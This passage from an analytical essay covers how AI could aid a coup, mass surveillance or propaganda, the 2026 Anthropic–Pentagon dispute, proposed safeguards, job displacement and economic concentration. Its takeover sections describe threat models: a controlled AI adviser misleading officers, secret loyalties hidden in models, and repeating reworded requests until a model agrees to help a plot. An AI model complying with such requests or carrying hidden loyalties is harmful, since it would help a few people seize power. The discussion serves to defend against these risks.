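| A plotter secretly builds a private force | Automated factories and a large lead in weapons research | Outside oversight of weapons research and factories |
| A leader or officers use AI in a conventional takeover | Better advice, propaganda and surveillance than opponents have | Share these abilities, and ban partisan use of government AI |

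A coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the armed forces stayed out. Plotters often persuade others to stay out by making success look certain. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that their colleagues had already joined.

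The four military routes still look distant. In 2026, language models controlling a simulated robot could barely load a dishwasher, and most drones need a pilot. But a conventional takeover needs only software and could happen gradually. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI workers, a president could order a tax audit of every donor to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful on its own. Davidson and colleagues add that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, as some oil states do.

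### Watching everyone

A government that wants to know who opposes it has to complete four steps.

1. **Collecting.** It gathers social media posts, camera footage, phone records, travel bookings and location data. It can buy some of this from data brokers.
2. **Transcribing.** Software turns speech into text, and describes what each image shows.
3. **Linking.** A model works out which records belong to the same person. Names aren't necessary. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them.
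4. **Ranking.** The model reads each person's file, estimates how loyal they are and sorts the list.

Governments could already collect much of the data for mass surveillance, but they lacked enough people to read it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in 1989 for a population of 16 million. At the same rate, the United States would need nearly 6 million employees and informers.

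Using a model would be much cheaper. By a rough calculation, it would cost about $9 billion a year to transcribe and read everything American adults say, less than a tenth of what the United States spends on intelligence. Americans each speak about 16,000 words a day, or 21,000 tokens, which makes 5.5 trillion tokens a day for 260 million adults. Reading them all at $1 per million tokens would cost $2 billion a year, and transcription would add about $7 billion if it costs 4 cents per hour of speech. This is an upper limit, since no government could record every conversation today. Reading only messages and posts would cost far less.

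The ranking would contain many mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of a country's 260 million adults is organising opposition, and a model identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 234,000 organisers and about 2.6 million other people. A police force that had to prove its cases in court would find the list almost useless. A ruler who only wanted to deny people jobs or frighten them might not mind the errors.

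American law may not forbid much of this. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, but courts have generally held that it doesn't protect what people expose in public, and it only weakly protects records they give to companies. Amodei points out that mass recording of public conversations may be legal, which mattered little when nobody could process so many recordings. He would support new privacy laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

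US courts have begun to limit new kinds of surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected Baltimore's programme of filming the whole city from the air. But agencies have bought similar location data without a warrant, and a bill to stop them passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate. People also struggle to sue over secret surveillance, because they have to show that it affected them. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, but it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

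### Changing people's minds

Propaganda has similar steps. A model writes thousands of versions of a message, tests them on small groups, chooses one for each audience and answers people who argue back. Gary King and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to distract people from sensitive subjects. A model could already write that many for about $45,000, assuming 100 tokens per comment and $1 per million tokens.

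Conversation seems to be more persuasive than a fixed message. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It worked mainly by presenting many factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate.

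Views of candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model that supported one of the candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical video advertisement in earlier elections. The model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

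These experiments probably overstate what a campaign could do, because researchers paid people for their time and attention. A campaign would find it harder to get unpaid people to start a political conversation with a machine. A government that could influence the assistants people already use wouldn't have this problem. It could slant the answers to ordinary questions for years, and no experiment has measured the effect of that.

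So far, campaigns have used AI mainly to make advertisements. In the November 2026 US midterms, some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech he never gave.

It isn't clear whether these ads changed any votes, and voters could also hear the other side. Propaganda would be much more dangerous if one side controlled the best models and could silence its opponents.

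### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over who should set limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, and can't change the model or shut it off once the military has it.

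In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address".

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company had expected officers to call it for permission if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier can criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military can't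 depend on one that reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic, and the company itself accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But "lawful" uses may include most of the surveillance described above, which weakens the Pentagon's position.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon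 deal within hours.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the case went to two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misused the supply-chain label. By then the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might contain sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

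The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those two judges formed the majority on September 25, when the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The reasoning they suggested in May could apply to almost any AI company that fell out with the government.

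Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He notes that the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by September 10 and expected to move the rest by October.

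The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch its citizens or let weapons choose their own targets. Under Judge Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still buy from a company that sets fewer conditions.

### Would institutions stop a takeover?

The dispute somewhat supports the view that strong institutions would resist an attempt to seize power. A judge blocked parts of the government's action within four weeks, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their rival. But the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon on national security, and a leader would probably give the same reason for deploying loyal machines. Institutions also depend on people to act on their decisions. South Korea's parliament could overturn martial law because soldiers hesitated to remove its members, and a court has no troops of its own to enforce a ruling.

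Competition between AI companies offers another protection. In late 2026 at least two companies had models of about equal ability, with open-weight models some months behind. An opposition party or newspaper could use one model to expose propaganda written by another, and auditors could use one company's model to check a rival's for secret loyalties. This makes a takeover by the head of one company much less likely. Competition is a weaker check on a government, which can choose the supplier that objects least. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from. A government also has police and soldiers, which its opponents would lack even with equal access to models.

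Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders, and in principle a machine could do this more dependably than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training, and suggest that autonomous weapons might be banned from ever firing on a country's own citizens. But the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law and lets parliament end it, so a machine outside the parliament building would have had to judge within minutes whether Yoon was abusing his power.

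A plotter can also repeat a request to a model in private, whereas a general may report an illegal order the first time. If a model has a 1% chance of agreeing to each differently worded request, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that it agrees at least once. Refusals are much more useful if someone else can see the requests. Davidson and colleagues want developers to keep logs for several people to review, and to build models that alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. A government that held the weights could still train the refusals away.

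Their other proposals aim to stop any one person from controlling the whole system:

- Independent auditors would examine the weights, training data and code for secret loyalties.
- Security rules would apply to chief executives as well as junior staff. Developers would save a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people could detect later changes.
- Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that works separately from the AI.
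- Legislators from all major parties would learn what the most powerful models can do, including models that a company uses only internally.
- Governments would avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless they needed to do so to reduce other dangers.

Davidson and colleagues argue that these safeguards would help even though a leader bent on seizing power would try to remove them. They say many such leaders are opportunists, who might never try to seize power if no easy chance came up. They add that other powerful people could unite to defend the safeguards, and that a leader couldn't remove some of them alone, such as a supplier's terms of service. But the Pentagon didn't have to rewrite Anthropic's terms, because it could replace Anthropic. A law that limited domestic surveillance and divided command over autonomous weapons would bind the government whichever company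 it bought from, and a president would need Congress to repeal it.

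## How large a shock to jobs could such models cause, and has it begun?

Displacement means workers lose jobs, or employers don't hire them, because machines do the work. Machines have displaced workers for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, and the dispute is about whether a Nobel-level model would cause it.

### How automation changes employment

Most jobs consist of many tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, employers need fewer people for the same output. But workers can then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so each produces more, prices fall and customers buy more. Automation also creates new tasks, such as repairing the machines.

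Amodei uses the example of farming, where better ploughs made farmers more productive, and then seed drills and threshing machines took over whole tasks. Even when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Farm work declined steeply only when tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and today the share is in the low single digits. Workers moved to factories and later to offices.

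A simple formula gives the effect on employment in one occupation:

*employment afterwards ÷ employment before = A^(e − 1)*

A is the factor by which each worker's output rises. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. If competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 1/A of its old level and sales are multiplied by A^e. Each worker now makes A times as much, so the number of workers is multiplied by A^e ÷ A.

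If machines do 90% of the work, each worker can produce ten times as much. If they do 99%, the gain is a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of demand | Machines do 90% (A = 10) | Machines do 99% (A = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% fewer jobs | 90% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as many jobs | 10 times as many jobs |

Elasticity tends to fall as people get enough of a product. The economist James Bessen found that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought much more cloth as its price fell. Once people had plenty of clothes, further automation cut jobs. Nobody knows how much more software or legal advice people would buy at a tenth of the price.

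The formula also assumes that prices fall, and they may not. Some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France expect AI to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they don't expect to cut their prices much (Genre and Parpais, 2026). If prices stayed the same, sales wouldn't grow, and a tenfold productivity gain would eliminate 90% of the jobs. The firms' owners would spend or invest their extra profits, which would create some jobs elsewhere.

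More importantly, the formula holds only if there is at least one task that only people can do. With an elasticity of 1.5, an occupation grows tenfold when machines do 99% of the work, but it can disappear when they do all of it. Optimists and pessimists about jobs mostly disagree about whether machines will do that last 1%.

### Why AI might not follow the pattern

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat of the farming story, for four reasons. The most straightforward is speed. In about two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, while people need years to change careers. He accepts that speed alone doesn't prevent an eventual recovery, but it makes the transition more painful.

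He also points to how many kinds of work models can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so someone who lost a job in one field could normally try another. A model that does all three kinds of work removes those alternatives, and it could probably also do many of the new jobs that usually follow automation.

Amodei's third reason is that AI seems to advance from the lowest levels of human ability to the highest, as it did in programming. It might therefore displace people with lower intellectual ability in every field, and retraining can't easily help them. The evidence for this is mixed. Models have proved famous theorems but still produce charts that Epoch AI would send back, so their abilities don't follow human rankings of difficulty very closely.

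Finally, developers can fill the gaps in a model's abilities. People keep the job of loading a factory machine for years if it can't load itself, but when a model fails at a task, its developer can collect examples and train the next version on them. Models' progress on Epoch AI's tasks in 2026 partly supports this, though they still fall short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. Nearly 90 million Americans work in management, professional and office jobs. If one in five of these jobs is entry-level, which is only a guess, half of the entry-level jobs would be 9 million, or about 5% of the labour force. Losing them could bring unemployment to roughly 10% if none of these workers found other work. To reach 20%, AI would have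 to displace many experienced workers as well, or the job losses would have to cause a recession.

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs economists estimated a similar number of displaced workers, 6 to 7% of the US workforce. But their forecast is much milder because they assumed that most of these workers would find new jobs, as displaced workers have in the past. They expected unemployment to rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition.

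### What might protect workers

Slow adoption is the best-supported reason to expect a gradual change. Genre and Parpais found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. A lack of uses for AI was the main obstacle to using it more, according to 38% of firms. Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, and says that is why his forecast allows up to five years. He adds that start-ups with few employees could replace the slow companies, which would eliminate jobs even at firms that never adopted AI.

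Physical work looks safe for now, given how badly language models did at loading a simulated dishwasher. Amodei expects AI to speed up robotics and thinks this protection will give workers some time, but not much. If millions of former office workers trained as electricians and carers, they would also compete with the people already doing those jobs and hold down their pay.

Some customers will always want a person, which could limit job losses. Amodei is less sure of his answer to this objection, but notes that companies already use AI widely for customer service and that many people find it more patient than a therapist. People still pay for live music although recordings are nearly free, so a preference for humans can support some occupations, but it would have to support most of the labour force to prevent a shock on its own.

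Economists often mention comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Chips that do bookkeeping can't design drugs at the same time, so it may be worth leaving the bookkeeping to people. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the work will pay well. Suppose a model costs $35 an hour, roughly what Fable 5.2 cost at list prices, and each hour does as much bookkeeping as a person does in ten. An employer would then pay the person no more than $3.50 an hour. Amodei adds that even small costs of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring.

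Pascual Restrepo of Yale University reaches a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from accessory work, which growth doesn't require. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. They could be decent if chips stayed scarce and had very profitable uses. In the bookkeeping example, the bookkeeper could earn $35 if an hour on the chips were worth $350 in drug design. Wages would be very low if computing kept getting cheaper as it has in the past.

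Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study the path to that point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines become able to do ever harder ones. Each newly automated task lowers wages by leaving workers to compete for the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making the remaining work more productive. If automation is slow enough and there are always harder tasks for people, wages can rise forever. If machines eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they can start falling earlier if automation is faster than investment. In this model wages can rise for years before they collapse, so rising wages today are weak evidence about what happens later.

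### What has happened to employment so far

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025.

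More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the sample's total employment grew by about 6%. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would therefore be about 1% of total employment in the sample.

Two details suggest AI is at least partly responsible. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The gap has also kept growing. Young workers may suffer first because models are good at reproducing textbook knowledge, while experienced staff also have skills nobody has written down.

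Iscenko and Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue that the case for blaming AI is flawed. Interest rates began rising sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and high rates hurt some industries more than others. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this effect, the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points.

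Education is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings. When they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI was the reason, adjusting for education hides part of its effect. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they note that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT.

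French data show that hiring can fall sharply while the number of employees hardly changes. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. It found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap was smaller for older workers.

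But fewer people also left. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the number of young people's permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed jobs. Imagine a firm with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year. After changes of this size, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15, shrinking by only one person a year. But someone looking for a first job would find over a quarter fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

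Other studies have found smaller effects or none. ProMarket reports that in Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% by early 2025 relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Comparing jobs within one employer removes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), listed several other possible causes of recent employment trends, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United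 States.

The clearest finding of no effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. But the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

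National statistics don't show mass displacement either. Research that IO+ described in 2026 found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That is close to the average annual increase since the late 1940s. If AI had let firms produce the same output with 5% fewer hours, that alone would have raised productivity by more than 5%.

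### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Humlum and Vestergaard mainly followed people who already had jobs, and the American and French data suggest that those people are fairly safe. Such a study misses people whom nobody hired, because they have no pay or hours to track. Their Danish data also ended in 2024, before models could do long tasks alone.

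Estimates of AI's effect on jobs also depend on which groups are compared. Comparing occupations, as the ADP study does, also picks up differences between, say, accountants and cooks that are unrelated to AI. Comparing workers within the same employer removes some of these differences, but misses jobs lost when an AI-based start-up drives an older firm out of business. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used data on the careers of 62 million Americans to compare firms that advertised for staff to introduce generative AI with firms that didn't. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms, while senior employment barely changed. But those firms chose to adopt AI, and some may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

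Exposure is also only a guess about who uses AI. The French researchers had a language model rate what AI could do in each job, while the Americans used similar ratings along with records of what people asked Claude. A job can be rated highly exposed even in a firm that has never bought an AI licence. Firms' adoption of AI is still modest, which is one reason studies can't yet determine its total effect on employment, according to the French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

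In several of these studies, the change comes through hiring. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations had risen since 2019 because people had more trouble finding jobs, while layoffs and resignations stayed about level with those in other occupations. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

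This is far short of Amodei's forecast. The American gap grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030, when his five-year forecast ends, and AI may not be responsible for the whole gap. He would be right only if the change accelerated, which could happen quickly if models began to meet employers' standards on work that they now narrowly fail.

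### What would make it a catastrophe

Even a stop in hiring could cause mass unemployment without a wave of layoffs. If s is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one, unemployment settles at:

*unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)*

With s at 1.5% and f at 30%, the unemployment rate is 4.8%. If f falls to 15% and layoffs don't change, it rises to 9.1%. If s also doubles, it reaches 16.7%. Young people's trouble finding jobs is therefore a more serious warning than the low number of layoffs suggests.

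The table compares Amodei's forecast with two earlier shocks. For the forecast, it uses the rough figure of 9 million jobs and assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another. In the Great Depression, US unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to 25% in 1933. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports reduced US employment by 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, roughly a million of them in manufacturing.

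| Shock | Share of the labour force | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | 22% | 4 years | 5.5 |
| Chinese imports | 1.7% | 12 years | 0.1 |
| Half of entry-level office jobs, slowly | 5% | 5 years | 1 |
| Half of entry-level office jobs, quickly | 5% | 1 year | 5 |

The size of the shock depends heavily on how fast the jobs are lost. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Losing 9 million jobs over five years would add 150,000 a month to that figure, or about 9%. Losing them in a single year would add 750,000 a month, and jobs would be disappearing almost as fast as in the Depression.

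The Chinese import shock was tiny by comparison, but it did lasting damage because it was concentrated in certain towns. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment and incomes there were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the import surge levelled off. People who lost a factory job often didn't move to places with more work. A shock to office jobs would hit big cities with more varied economies, which should help, but if it spread across most occupations, workers might have nowhere better to go.

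Job loss does more harm when many people lose their jobs at once. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over their careers if unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Losing a job can also shorten lives. Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter followed men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the first year and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later.

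If AI models displaced workers by doing their jobs well, output would rise, whereas in the Depression it fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, leaving less to share. Amodei thinks growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. The country could then afford to compensate everyone who lost out, but it would still need a way to get the money to them. Otherwise, displaced workers would cut their spending and miss mortgage payments, which could cause a recession despite the better technology.

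### What governments could do

Amodei first suggests collecting better data. Government surveys are slow to show which firms use AI and whose jobs are changing, so Anthropic publishes an index of how people use Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish indicators from payroll records. Collecting such data is cheap and would help governments act in time. But AI companies control the usage data and have a commercial interest in what it shows, so statistical agencies should be able to collect it themselves.

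Amodei also hopes that companies will use AI to do more with the same staff rather than do the same work with fewer people, and that they will move displaced employees to other work. Some companies will do this while they are growing, but a firm whose competitors have cut their payroll in half may not be able to afford to keep its staff for long.

Retraining helps with some shocks. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Workers accepted into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were rejected, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. DG Trésor recommends helping affected workers change occupations. This makes sense while AI displaces people from only some jobs, but less so if a two-year course prepares someone for work that the next model will do. Until robots improve,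 nursing and the building trades are better choices than another office job.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less. Someone who goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000 might receive half the gap, or $10,000 a year. Unlike unemployment benefits, it rewards taking a job quickly. The United States offered a small version, mostly to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to trade, until Congress let it lapse in 2022. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed soon afterwards. Reviving the programme to cover job losses from any cause would be a good response to a shock like the one from Chinese imports, but it can't help people who find no job at all.

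The only real answer for them is money from taxes. Paying 10 million displaced Americans $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion, about 1% of the country's output. Paying every adult $12,000 would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 10%, which would be hard to afford today but much easier if the economy had doubled. Amodei favours progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. A tax on each use of AI would also discourage helpful uses, so taxing high profits and incomes seems better. Governments would have to change what they tax anyway, because most US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which would shrink as wages fell. How much they could raise from other taxes would depend on who owned the machines.

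The hardest cases are countries that lose jobs to AI but have no AI companies to tax. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced office work, much of it for American clients. If those clients replaced the workers with an AI model, the savings and profits would go mostly to American companies, and a wage insurance scheme in the United States would pay nothing to Filipinos who lost their jobs.

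## Would wealth and economic power gather in a few hands?

AI could concentrate economic power in three ways, and any of them could happen without the others. A few companies could dominate the AI market. Owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and shares in companies, could take income that now goes to workers. Very rich people could gain more influence over governments. For example, if twenty companies sold AI at cost, none would make much money, but employers could still replace workers with it and keep the savings. One company could also dominate AI while most people kept well-paid jobs.

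### Will a few companies dominate AI?

Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, which favours large companies:

*average cost = training cost ÷ quantity sold + running cost*

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and running it costs $1 per million tokens. A company that sells a quadrillion tokens has an average cost of $3 per million. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales has an average cost of $21 per million. The larger company also sees more of its model's failures and can train the next version on them. If models speed up AI research, the company with the best model might also build the next one sooner, though the evidence for that was mixed in 2026.

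Leading developers also need enormous amounts of computing, and very few newcomers could sign contracts as large as theirs. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments when it applied to sell shares to the public. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion, or 15 years of revenue.

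Other forces favour competition. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Open-weight models usually catch up within three to ten months, so a developer has little time to recover what it spent on training. To recover $2 billion in eight months, it would have to earn $250 million a month above its running costs.

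So far, the leading developers haven't made the steady profits that a monopoly would. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third, about 3% of its revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion a year in November, hardly more than in September and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Prior.

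These losses suggest that customers are getting much of the benefit. But they could lead to concentration later if developers that can't meet their commitments fail or sell themselves to richer companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses to support them.

The biggest profits may also go to suppliers. Nvidia kept more than half its revenue as profit in the year to January 2026. The State of AI, an industry website, cites reports that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing. Google and SpaceX both develop rival models, so each would make money from Anthropic's success as well as its own.

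Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI could become a cheap commodity like the internet or enrich the owners of a few winning companies, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He added that competition had so far kept access fairly broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026). The evidence from 2026 supports him. A small group of large developers looks likely, but a lasting monopoly looks unlikely unless one company's models start improving AI much faster than its rivals' do.

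### Who controls the companies?

People can control a company while owning very little of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how Anthropic plans to divide control after it goes public.

| Holder | Share of ownership | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | About 10% | One special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide |
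| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Mostly non-voting shares | Almost no votes |
| Holders of ordinary shares | Most of the voting stock | At most 49.9% of the vote |

The founders' 10% is an estimate. The 846.8 million shares Anthropic has put into a public benefit fund are about 5% of the company, so each founder's roughly 240 million shares are about 1.4%. If the seven founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will together own only about 2% of the company but keep the special share. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

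This arrangement could protect safety research from investors who want quicker profits, but it gives a small group a great deal of authority, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. In October, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Trustees choose their own successors, and the trust agreement isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on the judgement of eleven people: the seven founders and the four trustees.

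SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is more conventional. Elon Musk has about 42% of its economic value and 85% of the votes, according to 第一财经's *效仿马斯克？Anthropic拟在IPO前为创始人锁定控制权* (2026). Anthropic's founders will be less rich than Musk, but their small personal stakes don't make them less powerful within their company.

### Would owners gain at workers' expense?

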